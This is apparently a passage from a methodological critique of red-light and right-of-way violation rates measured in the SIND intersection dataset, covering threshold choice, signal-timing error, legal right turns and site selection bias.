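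The 1.85 percent right-of-way result could change with a different threshold for what counts as interference, and the team chose that threshold on the same SIND data in which they counted the violations. Smoothing may also have hidden some light braking. Testing the threshold on other intersections would show how well it transfers.

The red-light result is much stronger, because a lone driver who runs a red light still counts as a violator in SIND, whereas the repair of the Waymo data could relabel that driver's light as green.

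Remaining errors in SIND's timing affect only vehicles that cross close to a colour change. If the signal record were off by 0.1 seconds and the 545 violators crossed at evenly spread times during the first two seconds of red, the error would change the label of about 5 percent of them (0.1 / 2), or 27 vehicles.

The 4.19 percent figure may include legal right turns. The rule as Yu and colleagues quote it prohibits vehicles from passing on red and does not mention right turns, which Chinese law allows. If the software counted those turns as violations, 545 is too high. The main finding would still stand, because Xu and colleagues excluded right turns from their own count and found 29 cars running the red light at the Tianjin site alone.

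The percentage also describes only these four sites. Xu and colleagues chose the original intersection partly because they expected road users to break the rules there, and the rates that Li and colleagues later reported for SinD 2.0 vary widely between sites. The data show that these drivers ran red lights, and a developer can use the recordings to test how driving software responds to such violations. An estimate for Chinese cities in general would need many more intersections, chosen without regard to how often people broke the rules.
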